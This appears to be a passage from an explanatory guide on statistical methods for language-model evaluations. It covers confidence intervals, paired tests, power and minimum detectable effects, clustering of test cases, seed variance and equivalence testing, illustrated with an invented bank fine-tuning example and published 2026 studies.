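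The figure of 92.5% is also an average over all possible accuracies. For sixty cases, the normal-curve interval's exact coverage, calculated from the binomial distribution, is about 95% if the true accuracy is 55%, 92% if it is 80%, and only 81% if it is 95%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 5% chance of getting all sixty cases right, in which case the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. It has a further 15% chance of getting exactly one wrong, which gives an interval that starts at 95.1% and just misses the true value.

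Bootstrap intervals also shrink to a single point when the score is perfect, as with the kidney models' internal AUROC. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a 2025 mathematics competition with 15 questions.

The interval around the fine-tuned model's shock score is about as wide as it should be, because 55% is far from both 0% and 100%. The interval around its ordinary score of 80% is probably slightly too narrow. This would be a bigger concern for a model that scored 58 out of 60 on ordinary cases.

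### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The *Wilson interval* fixes most of this problem by changing where the standard error comes from. The usual formula calculates it from the observed score, which is why it collapses at 100%. Wilson's method considers every possible true accuracy p in turn, calculates the standard error that p would produce, and keeps p if the observed score p̂ is close enough to it:

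|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For example, a true accuracy of 42.5% has a margin of 12.5 points on a sixty-case test. A score of 55% is just within reach, so 42.5% is the lower end of the interval for 33 out of 60. Solving for both ends, with z = 1.96, gives:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for the invented shock score is about 42% to 67%. Its centre is slightly below 55% because the method pulls scores towards 50%.

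A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each true accuracy was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After S right answers out of N, the updated plausibilities follow a standard curve called a Beta distribution:

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

With a uniform prior, the posterior for 33 right answers out of 60 is Beta(34, 28), and its middle 95% also runs from about 42% to 67%. The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer, so it makes little difference with sixty real cases.

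The four methods give almost the same answer for 33 out of 60 but differ for high scores.

| 95% interval (invented scores) | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 42% to 68% | 92% to 101% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 42% to 67% | 92% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 42% to 67% | 89% to 99% | 94% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 42% to 67% | 89% to 99% | 94% to 100% |

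In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage, even in small test sets. With sixty cases and a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true accuracy 97% of the time, compared with 81% for the interval based on the normal curve.

The two intervals have similar numbers but different meanings. A method for 95% confidence intervals, such as Wilson's, produces intervals that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. A Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the prior and the results. Many people mistakenly read confidence intervals in the Bayesian way.

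Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one model is better than another. In the invented shock test, a separate uniform prior for each model gives about a 71% probability that the fine-tuned model has the higher true accuracy. A paired calculation with a uniform prior over the four kinds of case gives 76%.

### Which interval to use for a gain

Choosing an interval for a gain is harder, because it depends on the number of discordant cases, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the true rate of discordant cases is only 1%, a test of sixty has about a 55% chance of containing none. Every bootstrap resample would then show a gain of exactly zero, and the interval would have no width.

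Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many intervals for this purpose while building evalstats, a software package that picks a statistical method to suit the data. Some tests used simulated results, including extreme patterns in which one model almost never beats the other or both score near 0% or 100%. For the others, Arawjo drew small samples of real results from large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true value.

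The table shows the coverage of three kinds of 95% interval for a paired gain in right-or-wrong answers. No test had exactly sixty cases, so the table gives the sizes on either side.

| Interval for a paired gain | Simulated, 50 cases | Simulated, 80 cases | Worst simulated scenario | Real, 50 cases | Real, 80 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.8% | 87.2% | 1.0% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
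| Paired Bayesian | 97.3% | 96.4% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Bonett–Price | 97.5% | 97.0% | 91.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases, and writes that none of them reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data even at 100 cases. That is true of the simulated data, but the percentile bootstrap reached 95.5% on the real data at that size. The advice is sensible for software that must handle any data its users supply. For a particular test, the evaluator can check the number of discordant cases. The invented sets have 18 and 17, far from the extreme patterns, so their bootstrap intervals are probably only slightly too narrow.

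The *Bonett–Price interval*, which evalstats uses for paired gains, adds one imaginary gained case and one imaginary lost case, then applies the ordinary paired formula to all 62 cases. The invented shock gain now has 11 cases gained and 8 lost, and its interval runs from −9 to +19 points. The interval for the accuracy gain runs from +6 to +33 points. Both intervals are almost the same as before, because two extra cases make little difference when there are already 17 or 18 discordant ones.

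Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired gains. It draws 10,000 random combinations of the two models' true accuracies and the correlation between their results. It gives more weight to combinations that make the observed answers more likely, then takes the middle 95% of the weighted accuracy differences as the interval. Arawjo tested this method but chose Bonett–Price, which had better coverage in the worst scenario, produced fewer false positives and was much faster. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 cases, which doesn't affect a test of sixty.

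Researchers disagree more about the simpler Bayesian method that ignores pairing. Bowyer and colleagues call it a reasonable alternative that is easier to program. In Arawjo's simulations, its intervals had 99% coverage, which means they were wider than necessary. For the invented shock gain, its margin is about 17 points, which loses most of the benefit of testing both models on the same cases.

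For sixty right-or-wrong cases, both simulations support the Wilson interval for a single accuracy, and neither supports the percentile bootstrap as the default. For a paired gain, Bonett–Price is the easier choice to defend, since it performed well in every scenario and anyone can check it by hand.

### Exact tests when few answers change

An evaluator can also test a gain with the *exact McNemar test*, which doesn't use the normal curve or redraw any cases. It uses only the discordant cases. If fine-tuning made no difference to true accuracy, each discordant case would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. It is 0.008 for the 15 gains and 3 losses among the invented ordinary cases, and 0.63 for the 10 gains and 7 losses among the shock cases.

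Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, report both this test and paired bootstrap intervals. They used LoRA to fine-tune four language models on Arabic proverbs, poetry and cultural facts, then tested them on sets of 150 to 198 questions. Fine-tuning on poetry raised accuracy on idioms by an average of 2.3 points across the four models, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.3. This was the only average effect with an interval that excluded zero.

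Some of their results depend on very few changed answers. In one run, a model called Fanar lost 3.5 points on 198 proverbs after fine-tuning on cultural data, with a p-value of 0.039. That is a net loss of 7 correct answers, and the only split that gives this p-value is 8 lost and 1 gained. With so few changed answers, a test that doesn't assume a normal curve is useful.

The methods can disagree when very few answers change. Suppose fine-tuning had corrected five of the sixty shock-case answers and made none wrong. The percentile bootstrap interval would start at 1.7 points, while the Bonett–Price interval would start just below zero. The exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Arawjo recommends a less strict version, the *mid-p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and would give 0.031. An evaluator who tried all four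 could choose the result they preferred, so it is better to pick a method before seeing the results.

None of these methods accounts for how a model's answers change when someone repeats the test. Attia and colleagues ran each test three times, shuffling the order of the multiple-choice options. After fine-tuning on poetry, Llama 3.1 gained 10.0 points on the same 150 idioms in one run, 8.0 in another and 2.7 in the third. A bootstrap of any one of these runs would treat its answers as fixed and miss this variation. The evaluator in the invented example could run both models several times on each shock case, average the results for each case, and then redraw the sixty cases. This would remove some of the noise, but there would still be only sixty cases.

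## How large a change can sixty cases reveal?

The invented shock gain of 5 points has an interval from about −8 to +18, so fine-tuning could have helped or hurt. An evaluator could have predicted an interval about that wide before running either model. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a true effect of a given size, usually by giving a p-value below 0.05. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a paired comparison, both depend on the number of cases and on how often the two models disagree.

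### Why six answers have to change

The exact McNemar test treats each discordant case as a coin toss between a gain and a loss. If all k discordant cases go the same way, the two-sided p-value is:

p = 2 × (1/2)^k

If every discordant case favors the fine-tuned model, five such cases give a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and six give 0.031. Six cases out of sixty is 10%, so no gain below 10 points can be significant on this test. A gain of exactly 10 points is significant only if fine-tuning made no answer worse.

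Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, calculated the power of a sixty-task test under this rule. The study compared controllers, programs that check a language model's answer and sometimes replace it, on 60 mathematics problems and 60 tasks in a simulated house.

| True improvement | Chance of detecting it with 60 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | under 0.1% | 800 |
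| 2 points | 0.1% | 400 |
| 3 points | 0.9% | 280 |
| 5 points | 7.9% | 157 |
| 10 points | 56.3% | 78 |
| 15 points | 90.3% | 52 |

By the usual 80% standard, the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points, not the 10 that Sethi reports. Ten points is the smallest *observed* change that can be significant, and the table shows that a true 10-point improvement has only a 56% chance of detection. Even 13 points is optimistic, because the table's figures match a calculation in which every changed answer is an improvement.

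Replacing an answer helps only if it was wrong, so the number of mistakes in the original answers also limits the improvement a test can detect. The language model made four mistakes on the 60 mathematics problems. Even a controller that corrected all four and spoiled no correct answers would have had a p-value of 0.125, so the experiment could not have produced a significant improvement. Sethi admits to not checking this in advance. Three of the controllers never replaced an answer on these problems, so their results couldn't show whether replacing answers works.

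The number of cases the base model gets wrong also limits the gain that fine-tuning can show. The base model in the invented example got 30 shock cases wrong, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If it had got 55 of the 60 right, fine-tuning could have gained at most five, too few for the exact test to detect, although the test could still have detected a loss.

### When answers change in both directions

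Fine-tuning usually makes some answers worse, and each loss cancels a gain. The more cases change in both directions, the larger the net change must be to reach statistical significance.

| Discordant cases out of 60 | Least uneven split with p below 0.05 | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 10 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 13.3 points |
| 17 | 13 to 4 | 15 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 20 points |

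Of the invented shock cases, 17 are discordant, and they split 10 to 7. A significant gain would have required a split of at least 13 to 4.

The table gives the smallest observed changes that count as significant. The minimum detectable effect is larger, because it has to allow for bad luck. To calculate it, let d be the share of cases that are discordant and δ the true gain:

1. The paired standard error of the gain is σ/√n, where σ² = d − δ² is the variance of the result on a single case.
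2. The observed gain is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would fall short by chance.
4. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 standard errors:

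δ_min = 2.80 × σ / √n

Turning the formula round gives the number of cases needed to detect a gain of δ:

N* = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

With 17 of 60 cases discordant, the minimum detectable effect is about 18 points. The formula behind that figure uses a normal approximation, and the exact McNemar test is stricter. The exact test would detect a true 18-point gain only about 72% of the time, and the gain would have to be between 19 and 20 points to be detected 80% of the time.

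A true shock gain of 5 points would be far harder to detect. The variance is 0.283 − 0.05², or 0.281, so N* is about 880 cases. With sixty cases, the evaluator would detect such a gain about one time in nine.

The difference in gains is uncertain for two reasons, because the ordinary cases and the shock cases are separate samples and their variances add up. For a true difference of D, the number of cases needed in each cohort is:

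N* = 2.80² × (σ²_ordinary + σ²_shock) / D²

The invented variances are 0.260 for ordinary cases and 0.281 for shock cases. Detecting a true 15-point difference would therefore take about 190 cases in each cohort. With sixty in each, the minimum detectable difference is about 27 points, more than the entire 20-point accuracy gain. Even if none of the improvement had carried over to the shock cases, the test would have had only about a 56% chance of detecting the difference.

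These numbers can help in deciding how large a change a new test should try to detect. A bank might be able to collect 190 shock cases, but probably not 880 from real crashes. It could still rule out a large drop in accuracy, which takes far fewer cases than confirming a small gain.

### A trap in sample-size calculators

Many power calculators assume that each model answers different cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that a common-sense adjustment for pairing can easily make the answer half what it should be. The adjustment multiplies the calculator's number of cases per model by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' results.

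In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3. The correct number of paired cases is 1,028. A textbook formula and two common programs, G*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 per model, which the shortcut reduces to 515. The 736 is a reasonable answer to a different question, so the programs aren't wrong. But their convention includes the variance of only one model's score, while the difference between two models includes the variance of both.

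For the invented shock gain, the same shortcut would give about 440 cases instead of 880. With 440 cases, an evaluator would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the gain.

Kotawala also checked the correct formula against real benchmark answers. For three pairs of models, Kotawala drew the recommended number of questions at random 1,000 times, and 80% to 83% of the draws gave a significant result.

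### The resolution ratio

The sample-size formula can also help readers judge a published comparison. Kotawala's *resolution ratio* is the number of cases in the test divided by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one:

q = N / N*

A gap counts as resolved if q is at least 1. In the invented example, only the accuracy gain is resolved, with q at about 1.2. q is about 0.07 for the shock gain and 0.3 for the difference in gains.

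For a single comparison, q adds no evidence beyond the p-value, because it is the square of the observed gap, measured in standard errors, divided by 2.80². A result that is only just significant has a q of about 0.5, so q sets a stricter standard than significance does. Kotawala uses q to judge whether a benchmark is big enough and does not claim that a low q proves two models equal. That claim would misuse power calculated after the fact.

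Even very large benchmarks leave some rankings unresolved. Kotawala compared five small open models on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a total of 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. In one comparison on 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 by the normal approximation and 0.054 by the exact test, so whether it was significant depended on the method.

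The second version of the leaderboard includes MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions across 14 subjects. Among the top ten models on that test, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were unresolved. Most of these models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. In a smaller check with four more recent models and 1,350 questions, a 2.8-point gap between Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 was also unresolved.

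### When the cases are related

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Shock cases often aren't, since many may come from one template or event. If a model misinterprets a template's scenario, it may get every variant wrong.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much more alike results are within a group than between groups. It is 0 if the groups make no difference and 1 if every case in a group has the same result. The sum of m results from one group, each with variance σ², contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Its variance is therefore mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The part in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which related cases inflate the variance of a score:

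design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the sixty invented shock cases come from twelve templates with five variants each. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The sixty cases carry about as much information as 60/2.2, or 27, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, which widens the interval for the shock gain to about −15 to +25 points.

| Correlation ρ (invented example) | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | Interval for the shock gain |
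|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | −8 to +18 points |
| 0.04 | 1.2 | 52 | −9 to +19 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 27 | −15 to +25 points |
| 0.74 | 4.0 | 15 | −22 to +32 points |

Writing more variants of each template helps very little. With twelve templates and a ρ of 0.3, going from five variants each to ten would raise the equivalent number from 27 to 32, and no number of variants could raise it above 40 (12/0.3). Doubling the number of templates to 24, with five variants each, would raise it to 55.

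For a shock gain, ρ is the correlation between changes in the answers, not between the answers themselves. Some templates are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels out that shared difficulty. The correlation may therefore be lower for a gain than for a single model's accuracy, but it is high if fine-tuning helped on some templates and hurt on others.

Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects and found that the correlation in the gap between neighbouring models was typically only about 0.001. It was 0.036 for the models ranked fourth and fifth, because their gap came mostly from particular subjects. Each subject has about 859 questions, so even this small correlation gave a design effect of 31.5. That raised the number of questions needed to detect the pair's 6.6-point gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

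When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six out of nine. Random groups left it at four, as they should, while grouping by difficulty raised it to nine. An evaluator therefore needs a reason for choosing a grouping. For written shock cases, the obvious choice is grouping by template, and for historical ones it is usually grouping by event.

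### What happens with only a few templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of grouping on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark built from templates, each of which is a school problem with many variants. Qiu ran Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, on the variants, then drew sets of 100 problems 1,000 times and recorded how much the average score varied between draws. The sets had the same mix of difficulty but different numbers of templates.

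| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when redrawing whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

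The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, even though the score became more than three times as variable. With ten templates, they contained the true score only about half the time.

The last column uses a *cluster bootstrap*, which redraws whole templates instead of single problems. This is better than ignoring the templates, but it fails when there are too few of them. Qiu found a more extreme case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. For tests of 40 tasks, a cluster bootstrap over repositories had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two, and 0% with one, because every redraw then picks the same repository and the interval has no width.

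The correlation was about 0.74 for the mathematics benchmark's templates and about 0.04 for the software benchmark's repositories. The invented example assumes a value between these, 0.3. An evaluator shouldn't use any of these numbers for a different test.

Results from outside the test can supply a better estimate. Qiu estimated ρ from separate mathematics questions or from earlier systems' results on the programming tasks, then multiplied the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the mathematics tests and 94–95% on the programming tests. For the programming tasks, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as those from ten.

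The correction worked for the average success rate of single attempts, but not for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Qiu also found that ρ varied between systems, so a value taken from earlier systems suits a typical new system better than an unusual one. An evaluator measuring gains on shock scenarios would need results from several pairs of base and fine-tuned models, which are harder to find than results from single models.

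If no outside results exist, the evaluator can at least calculate the average shock gain for each of the twelve templates and treat those averages as the data. A t interval for twelve numbers has a multiplier of 2.20 instead of 1.96. With a ρ of 0.3, the interval would run from about −17 to +27 points.

### A clear result that became unclear

The main result of *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) depended on the choice of what to redraw. Lee built QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions from a database. It combines a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed rules for deciding whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. On a test of 80 tasks, it responded correctly to 53.7%, compared with 30.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model without the rules.

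Lee resampled the 80 tasks and got an interval of 11.2 to 37.5 points for the gain. But the tasks came from only ten template families, and resampling families instead gave an interval of −12.5 to +56.2 points. In a comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model that had worked examples in its prompt, resampling tasks gave an interval of 13.7 to 40.0 points, and resampling families gave −7.5 to +57.5.

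The wider interval for the first comparison is about 2.6 times as long as the narrower one, which implies a design effect of nearly 7. The 80 tasks therefore carried about as much information as 12 independent ones, hardly more than the number of families. The results by task type help explain why. QueryProof responded correctly to all eight tasks about changes to the database's structure, and the larger model to none. Eight such results can reflect a single rule that one system had and the other lacked.

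Before running the test, Lee committed to redrawing tasks, and kept that as the official analysis after seeing the results. The paper concludes that the direction of the effect is supported but its size is poorly determined, and warns that a bootstrap over ten families is unreliable. The claim about direction seems generous, because an interval that includes zero leaves the direction unsettled too, and Qiu's experiments suggest that a cluster bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when sources are few. QueryProof may well be better, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 80 tasks.

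### Variation that more cases cannot reduce

A score can also change when the cases stay the same. A language model may answer differently on a second run, repeating the fine-tuning may produce a slightly different model, and a provider may update a hosted model. An interval calculated from one set of answers doesn't account for these sources of variation.

Variation between runs can produce a small gain. Sethi sent identical requests to the same model, with settings meant to remove randomness, and got different answers on one of the 60 mathematics problems. Five of the six controllers scored one problem higher than the plain model, and the difference was on that same problem. Sethi therefore attributes the gain to the unstable answer and not to the controllers.

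Variation between training runs comes from the *random seed*, a number that sets the order of the training examples and other random choices. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned detectors of prompt injection, which is text designed to make a language model ignore its instructions. They trained each detector with five seeds and tested it on ordinary inputs and several stress sets, one of which contains harmless text that resembles an attack, such as security documentation.

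| Harmless inputs wrongly blocked | Ordinary inputs, mean | Ordinary inputs, standard deviation | Stress inputs, mean | Stress inputs, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 38.3% | 4.7 points |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 47.0% | 8.2 points |

Changing the seed made little difference on ordinary inputs but moved the stress results by several percentage points. This is partly because the ordinary rates were close to zero and had little room to vary. In log-odds, the stress results varied only about twice as much as the ordinary ones. Some other stress results varied even more. DistilBERT, for example, wrongly blocked an average of 25% of harmless legal texts, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between seeds.

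The stress set has 1,472 cases, so the standard error from the choice of cases is about 1.3 points for DeBERTa-v3, well below the 4.7 points between seeds. With sixty cases, the standard error would be about 6.3 points, and the choice of cases would add more uncertainty than the seed. Collecting more cases therefore helps a lot at first, until the seed becomes the main source of uncertainty.

Shire and Kim had this problem when they added harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. The share of stress inputs from public collections that DistilBERT wrongly blocked then fell by 7.1 percentage points. A bootstrap over cases gave an interval from 5.8 to 8.4 points, but the drop varied so much between seeds that a paired t-test on the five seeds gave a p-value of 0.13. The interval implied by that p-value runs from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 3. Shire and Kim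 call the improvement suggestive, relying on the test across seeds because they changed the training data separately for each seed.

Which interval is right depends on the claim. If a bank has one fine-tuned model and wants to know how that model will do, variation between seeds doesn't matter. If the claim is that fine-tuning on loan files improves results under shock, the invented test contains only one example of fine-tuning, however many cases it has. For a claim about the method, the variance of the measured gain is roughly:

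variance = seed variance / S + case variance / n + run variance / (n × R)

Here S is the number of seeds, n the number of cases and R the number of runs per case. Running each case more times shrinks only the last term. Suppose the invented shock gain varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one seed and sixty cases, the standard error would rise from 6.8 to 8.4 points, and the interval would widen to about −12 to +22. The evaluator couldn't estimate this variation between seeds from a single fine-tuned model.

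### When the model changes between tests

A model's behaviour may change even if its name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on 68 invented scenarios about certifying spacecraft crews. The rules have nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 right. In April, with the same scenarios, prompt and model name, it got 67 right.

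Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the improvement. In March, Simpson and colleagues had repeated each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong in all 70 attempts. They calculated that its chance of success per attempt was at most about 4%, but this treats the attempts as 70 samples of one probability, although they come from only seven scenarios. For any single scenario, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Even at that rate, the model would be very unlikely to get six scenarios right at once by chance.

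Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct answers to 60 over the same month, which could easily be chance. Opus scored 98.5% in April, above its March interval of 80.2% to 94.9%. That interval described how the March model might do on other scenarios of the same kind, so it could not predict how a changed model would do on the same scenarios.

Simpson and colleagues conclude that the provider had updated the model without announcing it. They work for a company that is deploying a rule-based alternative to language models, so evidence that a language model is unstable supports their argument. They also withdrew another result because they couldn't reproduce it, and had earlier found that their testing program cut off some models' answers. The set-up may therefore have differed without their noticing, which would cause the same problem for anyone comparing the two scores.

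A bank could easily make this mistake with the invented pair. If it tested the base model in March and the fine-tuned one in April, the 5-point shock gain might include the effect of a service update as well as that of fine-tuning. Six changed answers could turn a gain of three cases into a loss of three. The evaluator should run both models in the same period, use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and rerun some cases on the base model at the end to check that its answers haven't changed.

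## Does a clear accuracy gain with an unclear shock result show that a model is not robust?

A clear accuracy gain with an unclear shock result does not by itself show that a model is not robust. In the invented example, sixty shock cases are enough to show that the fine-tuned model falls short of a demanding standard, but too few to show whether fine-tuning helped under shock or whether it helped less there than on ordinary cases.

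| Claim (invented example) | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: shock accuracy is below a required 70% | 55% | 42% to 67% | Supported |
| No gain: fine-tuning did not raise shock accuracy | +5 points | −8 to +18 points | Unresolved |
| Carry-over: the shock gain is smaller than the accuracy gain | 15 points smaller | −4 to +34 points | Unresolved |

A claim is *unresolved* if the data are compatible both with it and with its denial.

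### Falling short of a required level

Suppose the bank decided before the test that a model must get at least 70% of shock cases right. The fine-tuned model's whole interval is below 70%. If its true accuracy were exactly 70%, it would score 33 or lower out of 60 only about 1% of the time. Sixty cases are enough to answer this question because the score is so far below the requirement.

The same score could be acceptable under a different requirement. A bank that needed only 40% could accept the fine-tuned model, while one that needed 60% couldn't tell whether it was good enough, because 60% lies inside the interval. The base model also fails the 70% requirement, with a score of 50% and an interval from 38% to 62%. The results therefore support the conclusion that neither model is good enough for a crash, but they are not evidence that fine-tuning made the model fragile.

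The verdict also depends on the sixty cases being independent. If they came from twelve templates with five variants each, and correct answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.3 within templates, the interval would widen to about 36% to 74%, which would leave the level claim unresolved too.

### No clear gain is not the same as no gain

The shock gain's p-value of 0.63 does not show that fine-tuning does nothing under shock. The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) warned against this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Doctors often called a clinical trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between treatments, although usually it had only failed to find evidence of one.

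One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, so they had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In a later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), Altman and Bland criticised researchers for dismissing the removal of children's adenoids when their trial's confidence interval included a reduction of 18 percentage points in the risk of further ear infections.

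This mistake can delay a useful treatment. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant effect. Together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but doctors took a long time to recognize the benefit because most of the individual results were not significant.

The interval for the invented shock gain includes both a loss of 8 points and a gain of 18, which is nearly as large as the gain on ordinary cases. A bank can reasonably refuse to rely on a shock gain that nobody has demonstrated. Altman and Bland similarly accept that it is usually sensible to require positive evidence before adopting a new treatment. But the bank would be wrong to conclude from the lack of evidence that fine-tuning doesn't help on shock cases.

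### Comparing a significant gain with a non-significant one

The accuracy gain is significant (p = 0.008) and the shock gain is not (p = 0.63), but this doesn't show that fine-tuning helped more on ordinary cases, because two separate p-values don't test the difference between the gains. Assuming that they do is a different mistake, which leads people to accept the carry-over claim too quickly. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, recommend comparing the two estimates directly, using the standard error of each.

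For the invented example, the calculation is:

1. The accuracy gain has a standard error of 6.6 points and a variance of about 43.3.
2. The shock gain has a standard error of 6.8 points and a variance of about 46.8.
3. The two cohorts contain different cases, so the variances add up to 90.1. They add even though the gains are being subtracted, because one gain may be too high by chance while the other is too low.
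4. The standard error of the difference in gains is √90.1, or 9.5 points.
5. The 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 9.5, or about −4 to +34 points.

The p-value for the difference is about 0.11. The interval ranges from a slightly larger gain under shock than on ordinary cases to a considerable loss of accuracy under shock. With this many discordant cases, the interval would have excluded zero only if the fine-tuned model had shown no net gain on the shock cases.

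Gelman and Stern wrote about this error in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). An earlier blog post by Gelman, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gives an example very close to the invented one. In one experiment, the estimated effect is 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant, and in another it is 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference between the two estimates is 15 with a standard error of 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

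The problem also arises when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would treat as no evidence and very strong evidence. If they came from two identical experiments, the results would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

*When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from Statistics Done Wrong, reports that a huge proportion of neuroscience papers make this error. It also describes a study which concluded that having more older brothers, but not more older sisters, makes a man more likely to be homosexual. The study found a significant effect for brothers and no significant effect for sisters, but that doesn't mean the two effects differ significantly from each other.

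### Ruling out a loss that matters

An unclear shock result can still show that the fine-tuned model isn't much worse in a crash, which may be all the bank needs to know before switching models. In a *non-inferiority test*, the evaluator sets a margin, the smallest loss that would matter, and concludes that the fine-tuned model is non-inferior if the data rule out a loss that large.

Only a loss matters here, so the test is one-sided and puts the usual 5% error rate entirely at the lower end of the interval. That end is the same as the lower end of an ordinary 90% interval. For the invented shock gain, the 90% interval is 5 ± 1.645 × 6.8, or about −6 to +16 points, which rules out a loss of 10 points but not a loss of 5. If the cases came from the twelve templates, with the same correlation of 0.3 between changes in the answers, the lower end would be about −12 and a 10-point loss would remain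 possible.

An *equivalence test* checks whether a difference is unimportant in both directions. The evaluator chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that everyone agrees to ignore. The standard method is *two one-sided tests* (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann developed for comparing drugs and the psychologist Daniël Lakens helped popularise. One test is used to rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other to rule out a gain that large. Both succeed if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin.

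The invented shock gain fails a test of equivalence to zero within 10 points either way, because its 90% interval extends to +16. No result with 17 discordant cases out of 60 could have passed. Even if the models had tied, the interval would have been more than 22 points wide, too wide to fit between −10 and +10.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for the number of cases an equivalence test needs. The number depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the cases are. Singh aims for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, but the published sample sizes give only about 60%, because they account for the interval crossing only one end of the margin when it could cross either. Correcting this raises the requirement in one of Singh's examples from 2,730 test items to about 3,780. With the corrected formula, the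 evaluator in the invented example would need about 240 shock cases to show equivalence within 10 points, and about 970 to show it within 5.

Tests with about sixty cases can show equivalence when scores vary less than they do in the shock test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests eight models for equivalence within 5 points, using 62 questions per model. At that size, the 90% interval can fit inside the margin only if the scores have a standard deviation below about 17 points. The gain on a single right-or-wrong shock case has a standard deviation of 53 points.

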